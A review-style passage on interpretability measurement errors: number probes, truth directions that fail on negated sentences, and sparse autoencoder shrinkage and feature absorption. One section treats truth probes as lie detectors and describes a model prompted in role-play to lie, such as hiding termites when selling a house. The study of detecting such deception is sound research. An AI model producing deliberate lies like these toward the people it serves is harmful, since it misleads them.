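A token has the same embedding wherever it appears. If the embedding for 4 is slightly wrong, the error is systematic for that number because it recurs in every sum that contains a 4. Kadlčík and colleagues looked for such effects by counting how many of each model's arithmetic errors involved a number that the sinusoidal probe decoded incorrectly. The share ranged from 0% for subtraction in Llama 3 8B to 41% for addition in OLMo 2 13B.

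We can interpret these shares only by comparing them with chance. If a probe misread 20% of all numbers, 36% of random pairs would contain at least one misread number. For Llama 3 1B, we can roughly calculate the chance level from the four misread numbers. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread number in range, and it appears in 0.4% of pairs. The reported share among addition errors is 4.6%, more than ten times as high. For subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 together appear in 0.6% of pairs, and the share among errors is 0.4%. In this model, the link between misread numbers and arithmetic errors is therefore clear for addition but absent for subtraction.

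Kadlčík and colleagues also tried to repair the four embeddings. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. Errors in additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and errors in multiplications fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. This improvement in the model's own arithmetic suggests that at least some of the embeddings had a real feature error, although four numbers are a very small sample.

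Follow-up work found an error that seems to come from the probe rather than the network. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built a new sinusoidal probe that learns the period, height and starting point of each wave. They also used it to decode days of the week and months, and all its errors fell on the first item in the list, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. An error in the network's representation of Monday would have stayed with Monday. The researchers suspect that the probe has trouble reading position zero.

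### The probe's training text

Štefánik and colleagues also applied sinusoidal probes to ordinary text, including recipes and medical records, at every layer of six models. The probes usually decoded more than 90% of the numbers, and most of the poor results came from the first and last layers. Probes fitted to artificial arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text, but those fitted to ordinary text also worked on the artificial prompts.

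Yuchi and colleagues found similar differences with linear probes that predict a number's logarithm. In Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% on artificial questions but 19% on scientific papers. A probe fitted only to ordinary decimal numbers explained 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, whereas one fitted to both notations explained over 99%.

General-purpose tools can misread numbers more often than probes designed for them. TunedLens predicts a model's final output from the activations at a middle layer. When Štefánik and colleagues used it on long numbers split over several tokens, it recovered the previous part of the number about 50% of the time, while their sinusoidal probe recovered it 99% of the time from the same activations.

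### A compressed number line

Several studies report that language models space small numbers far apart and large ones close together. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took numbers near successive powers of ten and reduced their activations to one dimension in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares uses the true values to choose the direction, much as a linear probe does.

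They summarised the spacing with an index β, the factor by which the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. β is 10 for an evenly spaced number line and 1 for a logarithmic one. With PCA, β was between 0.5 and 1.4 in all six models. With partial least squares, it was between 1.1 and 4.7 in five models and about 15 in Mistral-7B.

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals the compression, because partial least squares stretches the scale to match the target. The method matters, but on their own index five of the six models fall well short of even spacing with either method. Their control, which used random strings of letters ordered by length, raises a more serious problem. In Pythia-2.8B, β was 0.53 for the strings and 0.54 for the numbers, so some of the crowding may reflect how many tokens a number takes.

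*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variance in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Nearly all of these numbers are single tokens in that model, so length in tokens cannot be the reason. The logarithmic compression is also not an artefact of a probe, because the measurement used no probe fitted to the true values.

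A scale map can undo uneven spacing, so the spacing alone is not an error. It causes errors if noise of a constant size is added on the compressed scale, because noise that turns 10 into 10.5 will then turn 1,000 into 1,050. A probe trained to predict logarithms, like Zhu and colleagues' probe, also tends to make errors in proportion to the number, whatever the feature is like. Embeddings of numbers up to 999 can be decoded exactly, which suggests that compression loses little precision in that range. A network could both represent size on a compressed scale and have a set of waves that identify the exact number.

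Cacioli explains that linear probes can succeed on a logarithmic code because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. A probe can also succeed simply because it has more activations than numbers to fit. Cacioli's linear probe had 4,096 activations and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted perfectly at every layer and gave no information about the code's shape.

### When a straight-line probe succeeds

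Adding waves to the circle of ten digits lets a linear probe succeed, but it does not turn the code into a number line. Suppose the network also stores waves with periods of 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, all of the same height. The best linear probe now returns every digit exactly. But a linear prediction of the activations from the digit explains only about 10% of their variance. The other 90% comes from the part of the code that rises and falls as the digit increases.

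Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use this second calculation as a test, which they call reverse predictivity:

R²_rev = (variance in the activations explained by a straight-line function of the target) / (total variance in the activations)

Mathematically, a network with enough random features allows an accurate linear reading of almost any smooth target. In a simulation with two target quantities, a network with random weights and about 100 features gave nearly perfect readings, but its R²_rev settled at only about 0.2 as the network grew. A network trained to report the targets, with a penalty on large weights, reached an R²_rev of 0.99. Without the penalty, the readings were just as good, but R²_rev was 0.78.

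They then tested image networks on drawn scenes in which they knew every object's position. In the network DINOv3-B/16, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in position, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. In a random network of the same design, the positions explained 2%, so training had increased position's share of the variance, though it remained small. When probes fitted to one drawing style were applied to another, the average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

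Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, but their argument also applies to the numbers in them. A linear probe may succeed even when the network doesn't store numbers along a line, and may fail even when the numbers are precise. A low R²_rev doesn't show that the numbers are inaccurate either. The ten digits on their waves are exact, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful code along a curve will score low.

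### Strong features and weak ones

A method that looks for the largest source of variance will find whatever the network represents most strongly, which may not be what matters most to its output. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed this by training a small network to answer two unrelated yes/no questions about each input. One answer was a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated non-linear one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple answer accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%.

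The network can use the simple and complicated answers equally well, because the size of a signal matters little if the next layer can amplify it. A signal with a tenth of the variance is smaller by a factor of √10, so a weight about 3.2 times as large makes up for the difference. In a plot of the main principal components, however, the inputs clustered clearly by the simple answer and showed almost no trace of the complicated one.

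This is partly because networks tend to learn simple functions first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the complicated function first. A non-linear function can also be computed in several ways, and a network may spread its variance over more than one of them. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in other networks, including transformers, the type used for language models. Features that are more common in the training data also tend to be stronger.

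This limits what we can conclude from the logarithmic number line. PCA and distance measurements show that approximate size dominates the activations, but the model could still rely mostly on the exact waves for addition, even if they carry much less variance. In Cacioli's interventions, the strength of the logarithmic pattern also didn't match its measured effect on the model's behavior. In an early layer of Llama-3-8B, changing the activations along the direction for size affected the model's comparisons 4.1 times as much as a change in a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Later layers may still use size in some way that a change along one direction doesn't affect.

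Weak features are also easier to misread. Researchers often fit linear probes with a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regression, as Zhu and colleagues did. Suppose a single activation follows the target exactly, with variance v, and the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a penalty of λ, the probe's reading is

M = v / (v + λ) · T

With a penalty of λ = 0.1, a probe's readings are 91% of the true value for a strong feature (v = 1) but only 50% for a weak one (v = 0.1), even though the weak feature is just as accurate. The penalty alone makes the weak feature appear heavily compressed. Kutluozen and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in their random image network, whose features had low variance. Their linear probes explained 33% of the variance in position with a fixed penalty and 66% with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

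## Truth directions that fail on negated sentences

When a language model processes a sentence, its activations tend to differ along a particular direction depending on whether the sentence is true ("The city of Bhopal is in India") or false ("Indium has the symbol As"). Researchers call this a truth direction, and some hope to use it to detect when a model is lying. But in 2023 two philosophers found that probes for truth made systematic errors on sentences containing the word "not".

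### Finding a truth direction

To find a truth direction, researchers give the model sentences with known truth values, one at a time. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because only there can the model have taken the whole sentence into account. The simplest way to get a direction from these activations is mass-mean probing, which Marks and Tegmark introduced in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023):

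w = (average activation for true sentences) − (average activation for false sentences)

For a new sentence with activations a, the reading is

M = w · (a − μ)

where μ is the average over all the sentences. A positive reading counts as "true". Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts w to make the labels of the training sentences as probable as possible.

Researchers often judge a direction by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the line-breaking test. An AUROC of 1 means every true sentence gets a higher reading than every false one, 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance, and 0 means every false sentence gets a higher reading than every true one.

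*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes themselves create the separation between true and false sentences by applying them to Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On sentences about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

### The tests on negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early probe for truth, a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not rely on subject matter (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this test on Meta's LLaMA 30b and then added negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. The accuracies below are for three late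 layers.

| Test sentences | Training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated sentences about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences about companies | Other topics | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences about companies | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

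An accuracy of 37% suggests a systematic error, because a probe whose answers were unrelated to the truth would be right half the time. Reversing every answer would raise the accuracy to 63%.

Adding negated sentences to the training set helped only a little, possibly because there were so few of them. The 550 negated sentences about companies made up about 3% of a training set that also had some 16,000 affirmative sentences.

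Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe without labels on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. For each pair, the probe's two outputs should add up to 1, and one should be close to 0. The probes met both conditions, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation instead of truth.

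Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes trained on labels had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. Their evidence came from a single model and did not establish what the probes had learned.

### A direction that changes sign

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They collected true and false sentences on six topics, added a negated version of each sentence, and recorded the activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They then described each activation vector as

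a ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The average μ is specific to each topic and sentence form. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares.

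A probe with direction w gives the reading

M = w · (a − μ) = τ · (g + p · q)

where g = w · t_G and q = w · t_P. The values of g and q therefore depend on the probe as well as on the network. Two invented probes show what can happen:

| Sentence | g = 1, q = 1.5 | g = 1, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| False, affirmative | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| True, negated | −0.5 | +0.5 |
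| False, negated | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With q = 1.5, the probe gives +2.5 for "Paris is in France" and +0.5 for "Paris is not in France", so it classifies both as true. If the readings also have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the probe correctly classifies about 99% of affirmative sentences and 31% of negated ones.

With q = 0.5, the sign is always right without noise, but the readings for negated sentences are only a third as large as those for affirmative ones. The same noise then gives accuracies of 93% on affirmative sentences and 69% on negated ones. Anyone who used the size of the reading to measure the model's confidence would wrongly conclude that the model is less confident about negated sentences.

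We can also write this error as a bias function. Suppose we divide the readings by g + q, so that affirmative sentences get exactly +1 or −1. The bias is then zero for affirmative sentences, and for negated ones it is

b(τ, p = −1) = −τ · 2q / (g + q)

For true negated sentences, the bias is −1.2 when q = 1.5 and −0.67 when q = 0.5. For false ones, it has the same size and the opposite sign. In a set with equal numbers of true and false sentences, the average error is therefore zero, even among the negated sentences alone.

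The product τ · p is +1 if the sentence would be true without the "not", and −1 if it would be false. The polarity-sensitive direction therefore tracks whether Paris is correctly paired with France, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies the pairing. A probe that relies on this direction works on affirmative sentences but fails on negated ones.

### Training on both forms

If every training sentence is affirmative, p is always +1, and the difference between the averages for true and false sentences is 2 · (t_G + t_P). The data contain nothing that could separate the two directions. If half of the true sentences and half of the false ones are negated, the t_P terms cancel:

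(average for true sentences) − (average for false sentences) = 2 · t_G

The same cancellation works for the readings. In the invented case with q = 1.5, true sentences have readings of +2.5 and −0.5. Half their sum is g = 1, and half their difference is q = 1.5.

If a share s of the training sentences is affirmative, mass-mean probing finds the direction t_G + (2s − 1) · t_P. On a training set like Levinstein and Herrmann's, with 3% negated sentences, it would find about t_G + 0.93 · t_P, which is close to the t_G + t_P it would find with no negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann used neural networks as probes instead of mass-mean probing, so this calculation can only suggest why the extra training data did so little.

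A direction equal to t_G can still have a component along t_P if the two are not perpendicular. Logistic regression trained on both forms can avoid this by fitting a w perpendicular to t_P, which makes q zero.

Bürger and colleagues tested the directions on topics left out of training. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones, as the model predicts. Their classifier, which combines the reading along t_G with a small correction for polarity, was right 93.9% of the time on new topics, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression trained on both kinds of sentence. Most of the improvement over earlier probes therefore seems to come from the balanced training data.

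Estimating t_G separately helped more on new kinds of sentence. The classifier did better than logistic regression on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower on German translations than on the English originals. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P, as if p were 0. The classifier was right on at least 98% of these comparisons, compared with 90% to 92% for logistic regression.

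True and false sentences about cities separated perfectly along t_G, but the classifier still got about 200 of the 1,496 sentences wrong, all of them false sentences that it classified as true. The cut-off learned from other topics was in the wrong place, which is an offset error. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so it cannot detect this kind of error.

### How the error depends on layer and model

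In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, which means they almost always scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, even though those probes were also trained only on affirmative sentences.

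Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each direction:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38% | 10% |
| 12 | 33% | 33% |
| Middle layers | Declining | Larger of the two |

These shares fit the formula for M. For a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative sentences, w is proportional to t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, g and q are proportional to the squared lengths of t_G and t_P, and so to the shares of the variance along those directions. At layer 7, q is nearly four times g, and readings for negated sentences have the wrong sign. At layer 12, g and q are about equal, and the readings are near zero. After layer 12, g is larger, and the readings have the right sign.

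Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity alone could not separate true from false affirmative sentences. The early layers more likely represent whether the city and the country match, and the model takes the "not" into account later.

The source of the error therefore depends on the layer. In a later layer, where t_G is strong, a probe that gets negations wrong makes a reading error, because the same activations contain a better direction. At layer 7, t_G is much weaker, and someone who calls the strongest truth-related signal a faulty truth feature may have chosen the wrong target.

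Bao and colleagues argue that the models, not the probes, cause the failures. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as success, and they tested only one layer in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B they tested layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A later layer might have given a better result.

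The choice of layer cannot fully explain the failures, since Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model and their probes still failed. LLaMA 30b may have represented negation less consistently than newer models do, or the small share of negated training sentences may have caused the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann did not estimate t_G and t_P separately, so we can't tell which explanation is right from their accuracies alone.

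### Truth, the model's opinion or common opinion

A direction that handles negation correctly might still track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that nearly coincide with truth in any data set people can label, such as "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "true or asserted in textbooks". One of these may be the actual target, z*, even though the researchers were looking for truth, z. Wrong labels make this more likely. In Azaria and Mitchell's data, for example, the statement that humans have five senses is labeled true. Most people would accept it, but it is not clearly true, so a direction for common belief would match the label better than a direction for truth would.

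Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. Contrast-Consistent Search requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. But the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1.

One can reply that a direction for z* still carries information about z. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, supports this reply with a definition of representation under which a stand-in must carry information that the system uses, as in Harding's criteria, but need not be accurate.

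The reply is correct, but we learn little about error from it. Suppose a direction tracks common belief exactly. In one set of 1,000 statements, half of them true, common belief is correct for 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. The direction then carries 0.53 bits of information about truth, out of a possible 1. In another set of 1,000, again half true, common belief is wrong every time. Every answer from the direction is then wrong, but it carries the full 1 bit because, as with the prism glasses, the reversal is complete and undoing it would give the truth.

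Researchers who want to find what the model represents as true need another target. If a model is wrong about 6% of statements, a direction that perfectly tracks what it represents as true will agree with the true labels 94% of the time, which is about the accuracy that Bürger and colleagues found on new topics. A direction that tracks actual truth with 6% errors would have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose coherence, uniformity and use as additional criteria for a belief-like representation. The invented probe with q = 1.5 is accurate on affirmative sentences but fails on coherence, because it classifies both a statement and its negation as true.

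Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the criterion of use with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster gets accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions or act on them. A probe could likewise get accurate readings by reversing a signal that the model uses without reversing it.

Tests on lies help rule out the possibility that the direction tracks text the model considers likely. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct role-playing tasks, such as selling a house with hidden termites, and applied their classifier to the replies. Across 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers, the classifier was correct 94% of the time. The model wrote the lies itself, so it must have given them a reasonable probability, but the classifier still marked most of them as false.

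However, the lies also contradicted facts stated in the prompt, so the direction may track agreement with earlier text. It could also respond to the incentive to lie. The classifier marked 82% of honest replies from scenarios with such an incentive as true, on average over repeated training runs. This counts against that explanation, but there were only six such replies, too few to be sure.

In a forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of several other features. If so, it could fail on texts where those features no longer occur together. One of the researchers agreed that they could not rule this out, and pointed to the range of new sentences t_G had worked on.

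Poulis and colleagues have since found sentences on which truth directions do fail. They tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations encoded whether the statement was true, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists.

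### Statements the model cannot know

The difference between a statement's truth and the model's opinion of it is clearest when the model has no information about the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, made up such statements by inventing names, for instance "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They added more than 6,000 of these, affirmative and negated, to true and false statements about cities, medicines and words. They then tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

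If a direction tracks whether the model represents a statement as true or false, its reading for a statement about an invented city should be near zero. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let two-way probes, including Bürger and colleagues' classifier, output "neither" when the reading was not clearly true or false. The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. A probe trained on true, false and invented statements did much better, on new sentences from its own topic and on other topics.

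Whether the confident answers are errors depends on what the probe is meant to measure. If Staakess doesn't exist, one could reasonably call the statement that the city is in Marbate false and its negation true. A probe that gave these answers would be right about truth but wrong about the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad labeled such statements "neither" because they wanted to measure that knowledge. They warn that human labels are a poor substitute for it even when the places are real. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training would not have learned whether the statement is true.

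They also tested whether the models use these directions. Just before the word that makes a statement true or false, they shifted the activations forwards or backwards along a direction. They then compared how much this changed the probability of the correct ending and that of a random ending of the same length. The differences below are in units of the remaining scatter.

| Direction | Extra effect on the correct ending |
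|---|---|
| Mass-mean probing | 0.155 |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | 0.411 |
| "True" direction from the three-way probe | 0.439 |

The direction from Bürger and colleagues' method therefore affects the output almost as much as the best direction, although it classified the statements less accurately. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction represents truth. The correct country for a city is also the one that most texts mention with it, so a direction that represents what people commonly write would have a similar effect.

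Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad further report that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites. Earlier work could hardly have noticed this, because with only two groups of equal size, the averages always lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the midpoint, and writing τ as +1 or −1 involves no real assumption. The three-way probe has separate directions for "true" and "false". Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line and 2 that they are perpendicular.

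This value does not by itself show that the models treat truth and falsehood differently. If the averages for true, false and invented statements formed an equilateral triangle, the arrangement would be symmetrical, yet the directions that separate "true" and "false" from the other groups would have an effective rank of 1.93 under the usual definition. The result does suggest that the invented statements lie off the line between true and false rather than halfway along it. Part of the reason may be that names like "Staakess" are unfamiliar strings of letters. Real but obscure cities would better test whether the third signal represents missing knowledge.

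## Sparse autoencoders that understate what they measure

Fitting a probe requires labels, so researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for, such as a character count or truth. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, and researchers then work out what each direction tracks by examining which inputs activate it. The original training method makes the readings too low by a calculable amount. This is a known error process, meaning one we understand well enough to predict an error before observing it.

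### From activations to latents

Language models seem to have far more features than a layer has activations. They can do this because only a few features are active at once and because the features' directions can overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate features. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

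x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here x is the network's activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a latent, which in this section always means a unit of the autoencoder and not of the network. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. The original training method minimises

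‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the latents and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making any more latents zero.

If training works as intended, each direction matches an internal feature of the network, and the latent's value measures how strongly that feature is active.

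### The L1 penalty subtracts a constant

Suppose that only one feature is active, that its strength is a, and that the autoencoder has found its direction exactly. The loss for a latent value f is then

(a − f)² + λ · f, with f ≥ 0

The slope of this loss is −2 · (a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative, and the lowest loss allowed is at zero. The best reading is therefore

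f = max(0, a − λ/2)

At f = a the reconstruction is perfect, but lowering f slightly adds almost nothing to the squared error while it reduces the penalty in direct proportion. With λ = 0.4, the readings are:

| True strength | Reading | Error | Share of the strength lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 100% |

This is a reading error, because the first column gives the feature's actual strength in the network. The error is never positive, and λ determines its size. It does not depend on how often the feature is active, because inputs without the feature add nothing to the loss. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage and have long known it from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

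Someone who doesn't correct for shrinkage could mistake it for something the network does. Suppose each reading is 0.2 too low. If a feature's strength doubles from 0.3 at one layer to 0.6 at a later one, the readings are 0.1 and 0.4, which looks like a fourfold increase. A feature with a strength of 0.1 seems to be absent, which could suggest that the network doesn't respond to weak evidence.

### Where the derivation stops holding

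The formula applies to one direction at a time. If two features are active together and the cosine similarity of their directions is ρ, both readings fall short by

λ / (2 · (1 + ρ))

as long as both stay above zero. With λ = 0.4, the shortfall is 0.2 for perpendicular directions, about 0.13 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.4 for ρ = −0.5. The error in one reading therefore depends on which other features are active. Barez and colleagues describe a further problem with strongly overlapping directions: several different sparse combinations can produce the same activations, so there may be no unique set of strengths to recover.

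The derivation also assumes f takes the best possible value for every input. A real encoder calculates each latent from one fixed weighted sum, which picks up interference from other features. This noise lowers the slope of a least-squares fit, as it did with the line lengths in the first section, so readings can shrink even without a penalty.

### Rescaling after training

Shrinkage makes the reconstructions too small. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained autoencoders on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. In the last layer, they were over 99% as long.

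They then removed the penalty and continued training with the encoder frozen, so the same latents stayed active on the same inputs. To judge the result, they put the reconstructions back into the model and measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse. The perplexity gap is the increase over the original model's perplexity.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the perplexity gap |
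|---|---|---|
| One scaling factor for each latent, without changing its direction | 6% | 16% |
| Scaling factors, directions and the decoder's constant term | 9% | 24% |

Most of the reconstruction error remained. When the encoder was adjusted too, many more latents became active, which defeats the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

A reader of the post asked why the missing constant had not been added back. The formula gives a constant of about 0.51 for the settings used in the post. But adding it back could not restore features that the penalty had reduced to zero, because weak features and absent ones then both read zero.

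The missing amount also varied between latents. Wright and Sharkey measured how much each latent's average value rose after the adjustment. The rise had almost no correlation with the feature's strength (−0.08), as the formula predicts, but it correlated with how often the feature was active (0.57), which the formula rules out. They suggest that interference in the encoder might explain the correlation with frequency, but they expected interference to affect rare features most and did not expect their adjustment to repair its effect. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the error but not its exact size for each latent.

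### Separating presence from strength

The encoder has two jobs. It decides which features are present, and it estimates how strong they are. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore gave each latent two calculations:

f = gate · strength

The gate is 1 if one weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The strength comes from a second weighted sum with the same direction as the first but its own scale and constant. The penalty applies only to the first sum. Because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no gradient for training, the first sum is also trained to produce a good reconstruction by itself, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

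To measure shrinkage, they defined the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

γ is the single number by which to divide all the reconstructions to minimize their squared error. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. γ is a better measure than the ratio of lengths because an imperfect autoencoder's reconstructions are shorter on average than the originals even when it has no bias. Gated autoencoders had a γ close to 1, while ordinary ones had a γ below 1 that fell further as λ increased.

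A single γ can still hide large errors in weak features. If the three strengths in the table above occur equally often, γ is about 0.78. This is close to the 80% reading for the strongest feature but far from the 33% and 0% readings for the others.

Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for a comparable reconstruction. Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and added separate strength estimates, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap between the ordinary and gated autoencoders remained. Apparently the penalty had also made the learned directions worse, which rescaling cannot correct.

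By 2026, researchers use the L1 version mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues. Three later designs limit the number of active latents without penalising their size:

- JumpReLU sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The large public collections Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, made for Google's Gemma models, use this design.
- Top-k keeps the k largest latents for each input.
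- Batch Top-k keeps a fixed number over a whole batch of inputs, so that complicated inputs can have more than simple ones.

If an input had three perpendicular features with strengths 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, an ideal Top-k autoencoder with k = 2 would return 1.0, 0.3 and 0. It would no longer shrink the two stronger features, but it would still miss the weakest.

### Silent on "lion"

The newer designs still have another error, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. A latent may seem to track whether a word starts with L, but stay at zero for "lion". A more specific latent for "lion" is active instead, and its direction contains part of the "starts with L" direction.

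This happens because one feature implies the other. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each activates both for the word "lion", with a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions, with a value of √2, gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of 1.41λ. Designs that limit the number of latents also favour the single latent.

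*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The result changed when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one. On inputs with only the general feature, the general feature's latent had an activation of 0.99. On inputs with both features, each at a strength of 1, that latent had an activation of 0 and the specific feature's latent had an activation of 1.42.

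Absorption can also be partial. In a second test, the general feature varied in strength. With the specific feature also present, the general latent's activation was 0.20 at a true strength of 1.0, 0.10 at 0.9, and 0 at 0.75. The specific latent contains a fixed mixture of the two features' directions, so the general latent adds only the part of the general feature missing from that mixture.

The general latent's bias function varies with the word, just as the truth probes' bias function varied with whether the sentence was negated. The latent is about right for most words that start with L, but 1 too low for "lion". If such exceptions made up 10% of L-words, its sensitivity would be 90% overall and zero on the exceptions.

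Rescaling the latent cannot fix this, because any multiple of zero is zero, and adding a constant would make it active on words that don't start with L. The problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction, which still contains the "starts with L" feature at full strength. The specific latent's value of 1.42, multiplied by its cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general direction, is 1. To recover the reading, a researcher would have to add up the contributions of all latents along the "starts with L" direction, but someone who already knows that direction can read the feature from the network without an autoencoder.

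### Measuring absorption against probes

A word's first letter makes a good test because anyone can check the right answer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. They fitted a linear probe for each letter and compared each probe with the most similar latent in each of the Gemma Scope autoencoders. No autoencoder matched the probes. Latents in the sparser autoencoders rarely gave false alarms but missed many words, while those in the less sparse ones missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

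One latent at layer 3 was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for "short" was active instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's direction as the first latent, but its value was about five times as large, so it contributed roughly as much along the "starts with S" direction.

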